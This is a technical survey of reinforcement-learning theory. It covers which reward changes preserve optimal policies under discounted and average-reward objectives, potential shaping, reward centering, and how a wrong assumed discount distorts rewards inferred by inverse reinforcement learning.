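Positive scaling of the reward preserves Blackwell-optimal policies whatever the original reward was. An additive change F does so only if it preserves optimal policies at every discount factor. Successor redistribution meets this condition, as does a constant shift in a process that never ends.

If adding F preserves the Blackwell-optimal policies of every reward, then F gives all policies the same return from each state at every discount. Adding F to the reward −F/2 gives F/2, so some policy is Blackwell optimal under both −F/2 and F/2. At discounts close to 1, this policy has both the lowest and the highest possible return under F, so all policies must have the same return from each state. The difference between two policies' returns is a ratio of polynomials in γ, and since it is zero throughout an interval, it is zero at every discount.

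Considering only discounts near 1 does not enlarge the set of additive changes that preserve the best policy for every reward. For one known reward, a designer has many more options and can add anything too small to reverse the best policy's advantage over its rivals in the first coefficient where they differ.

### Why the shaping term has to move with the discount

Potential shaping avoids this restriction because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is a different reward change at each discount. The return to absorbing states A and B makes the necessary adjustment explicit. Suppose a designer adds a bonus x for entering A and a reward y for each later step there, and leaves B alone. For an agent with discount γ, these additions are worth

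x + yγ/(1 − γ) = x + y/ρ.

A bonus x and a per-step reward y leave the comparison with B unchanged only if y = −ρx, so the charge per step must equal the bonus times the agent's interest rate ρ. A fixed pair of nonzero numbers satisfies this at one discount at most. For example, a bonus of 4.95 with a charge of 0.05 per step leaves the comparison unchanged only at a discount of 0.99.

Keeping that pair while the discount rises is worse in one respect than leaving the discount out, because a penalty of 0.05 on every step lowers the gain, and near a discount of 1 gain outweighs everything else. Suppose the potential of 5 is at B, where the agent ought to go, instead of at A, and the shaping term is the one for 0.99. Entering B now gives a reward of 2 + 4.95 = 6.95, followed by a penalty of 0.05 per step, so its return is 6.95 − 0.05/ρ, while entering A still returns 1. At a discount of 0.99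 the return from B is 2, the same as under the original reward, and the agent chooses B. Above about 0.9917 the return from B falls below 1 and the agent chooses A, even though the original reward favours B at every discount.

The potential Φ does not need to change when the discount γ does. As long as the shaping term uses the new γ, the shaped reward has the same optimal policies as the original at every discount below 1, and therefore the same Blackwell-optimal policies. A programmer also has to correct any stored rewards that include the old shaping term.

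## Which reward changes are harmless when only the long-run average counts?

An average-reward agent maximises its gain, the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. Leaving the discount out of a shaping term is harmless for this agent, although it can change the best policy for a discounting agent at every discount below 1. The discounted term is harmless for a discounting agent but can reverse the ranking of policies by gain.

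### The average-reward objective

The gain of a policy π from a starting state s is

g^π(s) = lim (1/n) E[R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ₋₁] as n → ∞,

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. The gain may depend on the start. A robot that always stays in the room where it starts earns that room's average, whichever room it is.

Dewanto and Gallagher sort environments by how policies move through them. In a unichain environment, each policy ends up in a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, so its gain is the same from every starting state. In a communicating environment, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. A policy's gain may still depend on where it starts, but the highest achievable gain is the same everywhere, because the agent can always travel to the best region and the rewards along the way don't affect the long-run average.

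The Bellman equation for the best policy is

h(s) + g = maxₐ E[R(s, a, s′) + h(s′)].

Here g is the highest gain and h(s) measures how good it is to be in s compared with other states. Adding a constant to h leaves the equation true, so the equation determines only the differences in h between states.

Suppose the grower has a tree that produces a new unripe fruit whenever she picks or abandons the old one, and a ripe fruit is now worth 3. Waiting and then picking earns 3 every two steps, a gain of 1.5 per step. Picking at once earns 1 per step. The equation holds with g = 1.5, h(Unripe) = 0 and h(Ripe) = 1.5. In Unripe, the reward plus the next state's h is 1.5 for waiting, 1 for picking and 0 for abandoning, so she should wait.

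### Why undiscounted shaping is harmless

If a designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any bounded potential, the additions over n steps telescope to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). This difference is never larger than the range of Φ, so the average addition per step goes to zero as n grows. This holds on every trajectory and in every environment.

With a potential of 10 at Ripe and 0 at Unripe, the grower's reward for waiting rises from 0 to 10, and the reward for then picking falls from 3 to −7. The average is still 1.5.

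The potential has to be bounded. If an agent keeps moving forward along an endless line of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the potential Φ(n) = n adds 1 to its reward at every step, which raises its long-run average reward by 1.

### Why discounted shaping is not

The residual identity, with the agent's discount set to 1, gives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracketed term averages to zero in the long run. The other term changes a policy's gain by −(1 − γ) times the policy's mean potential, which is the long-run average of Φ over the states it visits.

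Suppose an agent can circle in a left loop, where it earns 1.00 per step on average, or in a right loop, where it earns 1.02. The potential is 0 throughout the left loop and 5 throughout the right one. With γ = 0.99, shaping leaves the left loop's average at 1.00 and lowers the right loop's by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, to 0.97, so the left loop now has the higher average.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would still rank the loops correctly, because the bonus of 4.95 on entering the right loop exactly offsets the discounted total of the later charges of 0.05 per step. The bonus doesn't affect the long-run average because the agent receives it only once, but the charges lower the average because they continue forever. The right loop keeps the higher average only if (1 − γ) × 5 is below 0.02, which requires a γ above 0.996.

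Only differences in mean potential between policies can affect their ranking. Raising the potential by 100 in every state at γ = 0.99 lowers every policy's gain by 1, so their ranking stays the same.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) derives the same split for a navigation task that ends at a goal or after 324 steps. The potential is minus the shortest-path distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and γ is 0.99. An agent that never leaves the start collects 0.01 per step, or 3.24 by the time limit. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps gets about 0.94 from the task, 1 for its progress and 0.1 from the per-step term, or about 2.04 in total. The agent that stays at the start therefore has the higher undiscounted shaped reward.

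Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained their agents with the matching discount, under which shaping barely affects the ranking, but some agents with a narrow field of view still got stuck in loops and never learned the task. The researchers shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized instead of rewarded, but the failures remained. The per-step term alone therefore does not explain them.

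### The full class of harmless changes

The same count of dimensions that settled the discounted case works here. Let d(s, a) be the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. A policy's gain is the sum of d(s, a) times the average reward for s and a. The shares add up to 1, and the agent must arrive in each state as often as it leaves it:

For every state s, Σₐ d(s, a) equals the sum over all states s̃ and actions a of d(s̃, a) times the probability that a leads from s̃ to s.

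This gives one equation per state, but any one of them follows from the rest. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 brings the total to |S| independent equations for |S| states.

If every policy keeps visiting every state, each set of shares that satisfies the equations belongs to some policy. Two rewards that rank all these policies alike can then differ only by a positive factor and by a function whose average is the same for every policy. Multiplying the equations by potentials and adding them up shows that these functions are exactly

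c + E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

for any constant c and any potential Φ. The harmless changes are therefore constants, potential differences and positive scaling, together with successor redistribution, which leaves the average reward for each state and action unchanged.

The discounted equivalence classes approach the average-reward class as γ approaches 1. Shaping at discount γ with the potential Φ(s) − c/(1 − γ) adds c + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the expected reward for each state and action. With c and Φ fixed, this becomes the formula above as γ approaches 1. The subspace of harmless reward changes has the same dimension in both cases.

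At any particular discount below 1, the two subspaces usually share only the constants. Suppose a change F is harmless under both objectives, so that

F(s, a) = γE[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = c + E[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s).

Then the expected next value of γΦ₁ − Φ₂ does not depend on the action. Under the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, γΦ₁ − Φ₂ is therefore constant. By the equation, Φ₁ − Φ₂ is then constant too, so (1 − γ)Φ₁ is constant and F is a constant shift. In such an environment, only a constant bonus is safe for both a discounting agent and an average-reward agent whatever the original reward.

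Preserving just the best policies allows more. Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, prove a formula for the difference between two policies' gains. Without the extra regularising terms in their version, the gain of π′ minus the gain of π equals the average advantage, measured under π, of the actions that π′ takes in the long run. If every policy keeps visiting every state, a policy is therefore optimal exactly when no action has a positive advantage over it. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one if there are a number g and a function ψ such that

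E[R₂(s, a, s′) + ψ(s′)] ≤ g + ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the originally optimal actions and no others. This is the discounted condition with γ set to 1 and a gain added.

### States that the agent leaves for good

In the original fruit example, the grower has one fruit and always ends in Done, so every policy has the same gain. A designer could give her a reward of 100 for abandoning the fruit without changing any policy's gain. The three rewards in Unripe and the three in Ripe can take any values. The rewards for the three actions in Done must stay equal to one another, because she can repeat any of them forever.

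The harmless changes therefore span seven of the nine dimensions, compared with three for shaping at a fixed discount. The class is this large because the average-reward objective assigns the same value to waiting and abandoning. A designer who cares about what happens before the agent settles into its long-run behavior has to compare bias as well as gain.

In a unichain environment, the rewards in any state that no policy keeps returning to can be changed freely. If some policies leave a state for good but others keep returning to it, its rewards still matter. For example, the grower with a tree never sees a ripe fruit if she always picks at once, but under other policies she sees one every two steps, so the reward for a ripe fruit matters. Apart from scaling, her six rewards can change harmlessly in only two directions. The designer can add a constant to all of them, or raise the potential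 of Ripe, which adds to the reward for waiting and subtracts the same amount from all three rewards in Ripe.

If the environment has several regions that the agent can't leave, the gain depends on which one it ends up in. Adding a different constant to the rewards in each region is harmless if the agent's actions don't affect where it ends up, but can change the best policy if they do. Potential differences are harmless in both cases.

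### Potentials that depend on the action

A designer's advice often concerns actions, for example "wait until the fruit is ripe". Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, describe their work as the first reward-shaping framework for average-reward learning, and it allows potentials over pairs of states and actions. The shaping term is

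F(s, a, s′) = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a),

where a* is the originally optimal action in s′.

Under the optimal policy, the agent always takes a*, so every Φ(s′, a*) cancels on the next step. The policy's gain therefore doesn't change. For any other policy, the terms need not cancel. Suppose the designer gives waiting a potential of 1 and everything else 0. The grower who picks at once gets 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 per step, while the one who waits still averages 1.5. Picking at once is now the best policy for the shaped reward, even though the designer correctly advised waiting.

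The theorem therefore requires a different rule for choosing actions. Let Q* be the optimal Q-function for the original reward, which satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)] − g.

Jiang and colleagues prove that Q̂ = Q* − Φ solves the corresponding equation for the shaped reward if the next action in that equation maximises Q̂ + Φ. The agent recovers the original optimal policy by choosing the action with the highest Q̂ + Φ, not the highest Q̂. For the tree, Q* in Unripe is 0 for waiting and −0.5 for picking. Subtracting the potential gives −1 and −0.5, so picking has the higher Q̂, but waiting has the higher Q̂ + Φ.

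*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) uses the same correction for discounted problems, adding the potential back before choosing an action. If the potential depends only on the state, the correction is the same for every action and does not affect the choice.

Jiang and colleagues call Q̂ the unique solution, but adding a constant to it gives another solution, though this doesn't affect the choice of action. A bigger gap is that the shaping term contains a*, which the agent doesn't know, so in practice the agent uses the action that currently maximises Q̂ + Φ. The theorem identifies a solution of the equation but does not prove that learning reaches it.

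This estimate can be substituted into the learning rule of Jiang and colleagues, who build on R-learning, an average-reward counterpart of Q-learning that updates estimates of Q and of the gain. The sum Q̂ + Φ then follows exactly the same updates as ordinary R-learning on the original reward. With a table of Q-values, shaping is therefore equivalent to starting ordinary R-learning with Φ added to its initial Q estimates, as long as the agent also explores according to Q̂ + Φ. Bad advice then amounts to bad initial estimates, which experience can correct.

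Wiewiora proved the matching result for discounted Q-learning in 2003. Bahrpeyma cautions against applying it to neural networks without qualification. A network that learns Q̂ has to fit a different function from one that learns Q*, even if their starting guesses agree.

### Experiments with good and bad advice

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with advice written as logical rules, such as "always keep the human visible". A program converts each rule into a potential, which is 1 for every state and action from which the agent can guarantee that it will keep obeying the rule, and lower for the others.

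They compared shaping with ordinary R-learning and with shielding, which blocks any action that breaks the rule. In the cleaning tasks, a simulated robot looked for trash in a building, and in some versions a person walked around and made trash more likely nearby. In the cart-pole task, the agent had to keep a pole upright on a cart that stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. In a smaller test on a six-by-six grid, the agent received a reward of 100 in one cell and then moved to a random cell.

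| Task | Accurate advice | Flawed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, staying in the kitchen | Shielding led from the start and shaping soon caught up | Trash also appeared in the corridor; shaping learned to clean there, shielding did not |
| Clean, keeping the person in view | Shielding did best; shaping fell short of the optimum | The corridor also needed cleaning; shaping beat ordinary learning at first, shielding missed the best policy |
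| Cart-pole | Shaping and shielding did much better than ordinary learning | The advice gave a limit of 2 instead of 2.4; shaping beat shielding |
| Grid | Shielding did best | A wall blocked the advised route; shaping beat ordinary learning, shielding fell short |

In the cleaning and grid tests, each learning curve averages 100 runs. In most cart-pole trials, ordinary R-learning did not learn to keep the cart in range. Jiang and colleagues attribute shaping's weaker result in the second row to the random exploration that continued throughout learning, because losing sight of the person was heavily penalized.

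The results fit the idea that advice acts as a starting guess, since shaping helped early and did not prevent the agent from finding rewards that the advice had missed. But the results are reported as learning curves without tables of final scores, and the cleaning and cart-pole agents used neural networks, for which the exact equivalence does not hold. None of the tests compared the undiscounted term with a discounted one, so they do not measure how often the reversal in the two-loop example would occur.

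Later work on average-reward methods has mostly concerned learning algorithms. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adapts an entropy-regularised method to the average-reward objective and proves that its policy updates improve that objective. Adding a constant or a potential difference to the reward is harmless for such an agent too, but scaling the reward is not, because it changes how much the agent values reward relative to randomness. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to extend the shaping theorem of Jiang and colleagues.

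### Subtracting the average reward

In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank under either the discounted or the average-reward objective, but it can make learning much harder. To avoid this, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, subtract a running estimate of the average reward from every reward, even when the agent learns with a discount.

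Every state's discounted value includes the offset g/(1 − γ), which can be far larger than the part the agent needs to choose actions. In an example by Naik and colleagues, a policy cycles through three states and earns a reward of 3 once per cycle, so its gain is 1. One state has a value of 11.07 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 101.01 at 0.99. Centering reduces these values to 1.07 and 1.01.

They then trained Q-learning agents on a task in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. The table gives the typical size of the values the agents learned, rounded. The last column multiplies the uncentered values by 1 − γ, which estimates the average reward per step:

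| Discount | Centered | Uncentered | Uncentered × (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 268 | 2.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 1,434 | 1.4 |

With an average reward of about 2.7, the offset at a discount factor of 0.999 should be near 2,700, so the agent without centering had probably learned only about half of it when training stopped. Its performance also got worse at high discount factors, while the centered agent's did not.

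Naik and colleagues also added a constant (−8, −4, 0, 4 or 8) to every reward. All five versions rank policies identically, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently on each. With centering, the learning curves were similar. Equivalent rewards can therefore differ in how easy they are to learn from, and centering removes the part of that difference caused by a constant.

The agent's estimate of the average reward changes during training, but at any moment the agent subtracts the same number for every action, so the comparison between them doesn't change. An estimate that is off by k shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), which slows learning without changing which action is best. A simple running average is off in this way when the agent explores with one policy while learning about another, because it measures the exploring policy's rewards. Naik and colleagues therefore also update the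 estimate using the errors in the learned values.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) reports that this second form of centering improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm it tested. The four average gains in reward rate on simulated robots ranged from about 9% to 158%, and the average gain on Atari games was about 11%. The wide range on robots suggests that some algorithms handle a large offset much better than others.

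Centering does not carry over to tasks that end, where subtracting a constant can remove the agent's reason to reach its goal.

### Inferring rewards from an average-reward agent

The harmless changes are also the ambiguity that an observer faces when inferring a reward from behaviour. For an entropy-regularised agent in an environment where every policy keeps visiting every state, the rewards that explain a policy π are

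R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − E[v(s′)] + g,

where λ is the weight on randomness and the observer may choose any function v and any number g. This is the discounted formula of Cao and colleagues with γ set to 1 and a gain added.

As in the discounted case, there is one free number per state. Of these, v contributes |S| − 1, because adding a constant to it changes nothing, and g contributes the other one. If the number of steps is fixed and the reward may change with time, the ambiguity is greater. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) restates the formula for that setting, in which v can take a different value in each state at each step and must be zero at the end.

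Wu and colleagues developed an IRL method for the average-reward objective because earlier methods assume that the observer knows the expert's discount. Their algorithm alternates between training an agent on the current reward estimate and adjusting the estimate to reduce the gap between the expert's and the agent's average reward. Adding a constant or a potential difference to the estimate changes both averages equally, so the gap can't be used to determine these parts of the reward. The convergence theorem therefore guarantees that the estimate approaches a stationary point, where further small adjustments don't help, but not that it approaches the expert's true reward.

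In tests on five simulated robots, agents trained by this method often came close to the expert. On the humanoid robot they scored 7,379, compared with 7,137 for the expert and 3,580 for f-IRL, a competing method. On a four-legged robot f-IRL scored higher, with 5,460 to their 4,053. These scores measure how well the agents imitate the expert, and in theory any reward in the equivalence class would produce the same behaviour.

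Wu and colleagues also compared recovered rewards with true ones in two control tasks, using data from four episodes. Their method had a smaller error than IQ-Learn, a discounted method that they ran with γ = 0.99. They measured error by the span, the largest value minus the smallest, which ignores constants but not potential differences, so a recovered reward could produce exactly the right behaviour and still have a large error. The two methods also differ in how they learn as well as in their objective, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from dropping the discount.

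Observing a discounting agent as well as the average-reward agent would remove most of the ambiguity. If both agents are entropy-regularised and have the same reward, and the environment meets the rank condition, their policies determine the reward up to a constant. The argument is the same as for two discounts, with γ₂ set to 1 and the gain absorbed into the constant. The last step divides by 1 − γ₁, where γ₁ is the discounting agent's discount factor, so it multiplies errors in the estimated policies by about 10 when γ₁ = 0.9 and about 100 when γ₁ = 0.99.

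## How wrong can an inferred reward be if the assumed discount is wrong?

An observer who infers a reward from behaviour usually has to assume a discount, and that assumption may be far off. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how fast people discount future rewards vary fairly widely.

Suppose a grower with a discount of 0.4 picks her fruit unripe for a reward of 1. Ripe fruit is worth 2 to her, but waiting for it is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. An observer who assumes the correct discount concludes that ripe fruit is worth at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 to her, but one who assumes 0.9 concludes that it is worth at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which rules out the true value of 2.

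### A distance between reward functions

Skalse and Abate analyse this kind of mistake in general. They describe the observer's assumption as a behavioural model, a rule f that turns any reward function into a policy. In one common model, the agent always acts optimally. In another, Boltzmann rationality, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Here Q* is the return from taking a and then acting optimally, and a higher β means less random behaviour. A third model is the entropy-regularised agent, also known as the maximum causal entropy model.

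The agent's policy actually comes from a different model g, so the observer sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and infers some reward R_h for which f(R_h) is the same policy. The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if R_h is always within distance ε of R*. The definition also requires that any two rewards for which f produces the same policy are within ε of each other, that f can produce every policy g can produce, and that f and g differ.

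Everything then depends on the distance. Ordinary Euclidean distance doesn't work, because a reward and ten times that reward are far apart but rank all policies alike, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite order. Skalse and several co-authors had introduced a better measure, called STARC, in 2023. It has three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from the given one by potential shaping and successor redistribution, find the one with the smallest sum of squares.
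2. Divide that reward by its length, which is the square root of the sum, unless the length is zero.
3. Do the same for the second reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The first step removes shaping and redistribution, and the second removes scale, so two rewards have a STARC distance of 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. The distance is 1 if they rank policies in opposite order. A reward under which all policies tie becomes zero in the first step, so its distance is 0.5 from any reward under which they don't all tie.

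The distance is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the two standardised rewards. Skalse and Abate describe unrelated, perpendicular rewards as about 0.5 apart, but their definition gives √2/2, or about 0.71. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

Switching to a policy that is at least as good under the second reward can reduce return under the first. The largest such loss, as a share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies under the first reward, is at most a constant times the STARC distance and at least a smaller constant times it.

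### STARC needs a discount too

Potential shaping depends on γ, so two reward functions can rank policies identically at one discount and oppositely at another. In the earlier three-state environment, for example, the direct route gives a reward of 1, and the detour gives 0 and then 1.2. Shaping with a discount of 0.9 and a potential of 4 at the middle state changes the detour's rewards to 3.6 and −2.8.

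Suppose each state offers only these moves, so the agent has a single decision. At a discount of 0.9 the detour is ahead by 0.08 under both rewards. The first step turns both into the same small reward: about 0.022 for entering the middle state, 0.020 for leaving it, −0.022 for the direct route and −0.020 for each step spent at the end. Their distance is therefore 0. At other discounts the two rewards favour different routes:

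| Discount used in STARC | Best route, original reward | Best route, shaped reward | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Direct | Detour | 1 |
| 0.9 | Detour | Detour | 0 |
| 0.95 | Detour | Direct | 1 |

With one decision, the distance can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and it doesn't measure the absolute size of the loss. At a discount of 0.95, acting on the shaped reward lowers the agent's return by only 0.14, but that is the whole difference between the best and worst routes.

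### No error in the discount is small enough

Skalse and Abate consider behavioural models that produce the same policy for any two rewards that differ by potential shaping with the model's own discount. They prove that if γ₁ and γ₂ differ, such a model with discount γ₁ is not ε-robust to misspecification with the same model with discount γ₂, for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where some state has two actions with different next-state probabilities, and for any discount used in STARC, including γ₁ and γ₂.

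Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents all meet the condition on f. The theorem applies however small the gap is between the assumed and true discounts, so an observer who assumes 0.95 when the true discount is 0.9500001 still has no guarantee about how wrong the inferred reward can be.

The proof uses a reward F that consists only of a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a potential and γ is one of the two discounts. At that discount all policies have equal value under F, so an agent behaves the same whether its reward is F or −F. At any other discount F leaves a residual proportional to Φ(s′), so F ranks policies by how often they reach states of high potential, and −F ranks them in reverse. The STARC distance between F and −F is then 1. A suitable Φ exists whenever the agent's actions influence the next state.

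Suppose first that STARC uses the agent's true discount γ₂, while F is built with the assumed discount γ₁. The observer's model gives the same policy for F and −F, although they are opposites at the true discount. The observer therefore cannot tell them apart, even on data from an agent that fits the model.

Now suppose that STARC uses the assumed discount γ₁ and F is built with the true discount γ₂. Agents with rewards F and −F behave identically, so the observer infers the same reward for both. Since F and −F are 1 apart, the triangle inequality implies that the inferred reward is at least 0.5 from one of them.

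In the three-state environment with a true discount of 0.9, F gives a reward of 0.9 for entering the middle state and −1 for leaving it. The agent has no preference between the routes, so an observer who assumes a discount of 0.95 infers a reward that makes the routes equally good. This inferred reward is at a distance of exactly 0.5 from both F and −F.

The error can be larger if the agent has some reward R in addition to F. At the agent's actual discount, R + αF produces the same behaviour for every α. At the assumed discount, F or −F dominates the ranking when α is a large positive or negative number. Unless the inferred reward ranks all policies equal, it must be at least 0.71 from one of these two extremes. The distance can be as large as 1. An agent with a discount of 0.9 and the shaped reward in the table takes the detour. An observer who assumes 0.95 infers that the detour is better,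 but at 0.95 the agent's actual reward favours the direct route.

### Why the noise parameter does no harm

Boltzmann-rational agents have a second parameter, β, which the observer also has to guess. Skalse and Abate (2022) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong β doesn't affect the inferred ordering of policies. The same holds for the weight on randomness in the entropy-regularised model.

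Rescaling the reward can offset a wrong β, because β only appears multiplied by Q*, and multiplying the reward by a constant multiplies Q* by the same constant. If the agent has β = 2 and the observer assumes β = 0.5, the reward that explains the behaviour is four times the true one and ranks all policies the same way.

A wrong β therefore only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which is harmless at every discount, whereas a wrong discount changes the reward in ways that are harmless only at that discount. Multiplying by a positive constant preserves the ranking but not the size of the rewards, so an observer who used the inferred reward to decide how much money to spend on ripening fruit would be off by a factor of four.

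### How large the error is for a given agent

The theorem describes a worst case, since a single pair of rewards is enough to break robustness. The proof uses a pair of pure shaping terms, which few real agents would have as their whole reward. For entropy-regularised agents, we can calculate the error in each case from the formula of Cao and colleagues.

The true reward is R*(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ₂E[V(s′)], where V is the agent's value function. The observer's reward has the same form, with γ₁ in place of γ₂ and some other function v in place of V. Subtracting one from the other and applying the residual identity shows that, at the agent's true discount, the observer's reward ranks policies exactly as

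R*(s, a) + (γ₂ − γ₁)E[v(s′)]

does. Here v is the value function that the observer attributes to the agent. The error is thus a bonus or penalty for reaching states that the observer believes the agent values.

If v is constant, there is no error. But the reward with v = 0, λ log π(a|s), depends on the original environment, as the advantage function does. An observer who wants a reward that transfers better to other environments has to choose some other v, and then the discount matters.

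By the tolerance bound, the error shifts the comparison between any two policies by at most |γ₁ − γ₂| times the range of v, divided by 1 − γ₂. If the inferred rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and the agent's taste for randomness is negligible, the range of v is at most R_max/(1 − γ₁). The shift is then at most

R_max × |1/(1 − γ₁) − 1/(1 − γ₂)|.

If R_max = 1 and the true discount is 0.95, the highest possible return is 20. Assuming a discount of 0.9 could shift a comparison by 10, but assuming 0.949 could shift it by only 0.4. When rewards are capped, the possible loss therefore shrinks as the assumed discount gets closer to the true one.

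A cap does not restore robustness under STARC, because STARC measures error relative to how much return is at stake. Dividing all the rewards in the three-state example by 100 reduces the potential from 4 to 0.04, but the shaping still reverses the choice because the detour's lead shrinks by the same factor. To restore a guarantee, an observer would need to know that the potential is not much larger than the differences in return that it might reverse.

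Skalse and Abate find the same weakness even when the assumed discount is correct. They prove that for any continuous behavioural model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred reward's ordering. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not prevent this, because a large shaping term can account for most of the size while the part that affects the ordering stays tiny.

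### Restricting the possible rewards

Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might avoid some of the negative results by considering only a restricted set of rewards that contains no pairs like F and −F. The true reward has to be in this set. They add that if the set contains the true reward with 95% probability, for example, and the learning algorithm searches only that set, then a guarantee for the set also holds with 95% probability. Simple reward functions might form such a set.

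Rewards that depend only on the current state give a concrete case. Suppose the environment meets the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues, so that only constant functions of the state have an expected next value that is the same for every action. A shaping term that depends only on the state must then come from a constant potential, and F and −F drop out of the set. For an entropy-regularised agent whose true reward is R*(s), the formulas above leave a single answer, up to a constant:

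R_h(s) = R*(s) + (γ₂/γ₁ − 1)V(s).

An observer who assumes too low a discount factor adds a share of each state's value to that state's inferred reward. Suppose an almost deterministic agent with a discount factor of 0.9 walks along a corridor to a goal. The goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays there, and all other states give 0. The goal has a value of 10, and the three states before it have values of 9, 8.1 and 7.29. An observer who assumes 0.5 infers rewards of 9 for the goal and 7.2, 6.48 and 5.83 for those three states. The observer wrongly concludes that the agent is rewarded at every step along the corridor.

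The error is large, but it shrinks smoothly as the assumed discount approaches the true one. Apart from a constant, the added term is at most |γ₂ − γ₁|/(γ₁(1 − γ₂)) times the range of R*. For a true discount of 0.95 and an assumed one of 0.949, this bound is about 2% of the range. The sudden failure in the theorem therefore depends on allowing rewards like F. The remedy does not help if the true reward depends on actions, as the grower's does.

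### Evidence from other models of human error

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion but begins with a negative result. The paper infers a reward's parameters by choosing those that make the observed actions most likely. It measures the error in the human model by the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It shows that in any environment with continuous actions, however small the KL divergence allowed, some demonstrator is that close to the assumed model but leads to a squared error in the parameters of more than half the largest possible value.

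They construct this demonstrator by altering the assumed policy only at the exact actions in the data, and they consider it unlikely in practice. They then add an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount c as the reward parameters change. Under this assumption, they prove that the expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true and assumed policies. They apply this bound to two biases, one of which is myopia, modelled as a wrong discount.

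The assumption excludes the pairs that Skalse and Abate use. If two rewards in the set differ by a shaping term, moving from one towards the other doesn't change the probability of any action, so its logarithm stays flat instead of curving. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that real problems usually violate this assumption and that nobody has shown when log-concavity should hold. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

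In their experiments on gridworlds and Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game with continuous controls, small divergences between the true and assumed models did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They found the same with a bias derived from real people's demonstrations. These tests cover particular environments and parameterised rewards, so the worst case could still be much worse.

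An impatient agent can even reveal more about its reward than a patient one, if the observer knows the right model. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that in three environments, some irrational behaviour revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did, as long as the observer modelled it correctly. For example, a patient grower with a discount of 0.9 waits whether ripe fruit is worth 2 or 4. A grower with a discount of 0.4 picks at once if it is worth 2 and waits if it is worth 4, so an observer who knows her discount can tell the two cases apart.

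The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. In a longer treatment of misspecification, Skalse and Abate say the same experiments show that wrong models can lead to large errors, which shrink as the models improve. This fits the smooth formula for state-only rewards better than it fits the sudden failure in the theorem.

### When a discount that is too low helps

A wrong discount factor can also improve the learned policy. Xu and colleagues found that when demonstrations are scarce, inferring the reward with a discount factor lower than the expert's often produces a policy closer to the expert's.

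They used four kinds of task with nine actions per state and a 10% chance of moving at random:

| Task | States | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld-simple | 10 × 10 | 1 at each of 4 random goals |
| Gridworld-hard | 15 × 15 | 1 at each of 6 random goals |
| Objectworld-linear | 10 × 10 | 3 or 1 at each of 10 coloured objects, depending on colour |
| Objectworld-nonlinear | 10 × 10 | 1, −1 or 0, depending on the distance to objects of each colour |

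The experts had a discount of 0.99. Xu and colleagues generated 10 environments per task, and for each they sampled 20 candidate discounts between 0 and 0.99. For every candidate, they inferred a reward from 80% of the demonstrated state-action pairs and computed the best policy for that reward at the same discount. They then counted the states in the other 20% where the policy chose a different action from the expert, and kept the candidate with the fewest such mistakes.

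They tried two algorithms. One solves a linear program for a reward that makes the expert's actions best. The other, maximum entropy IRL, works with a fixed number of steps, so they tested it with assumed horizons shorter than the true horizon of 20 steps.

The best discount or horizon was below the true value in all four tasks and for every amount of data. The discount chosen by the validation test did almost as well as the best one available. With few demonstrations, as the assumed discount rose, the number of mistakes usually fell and then climbed steeply. The best discount was high with very little data, fell sharply as data increased, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues present these results as curves, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to determine.

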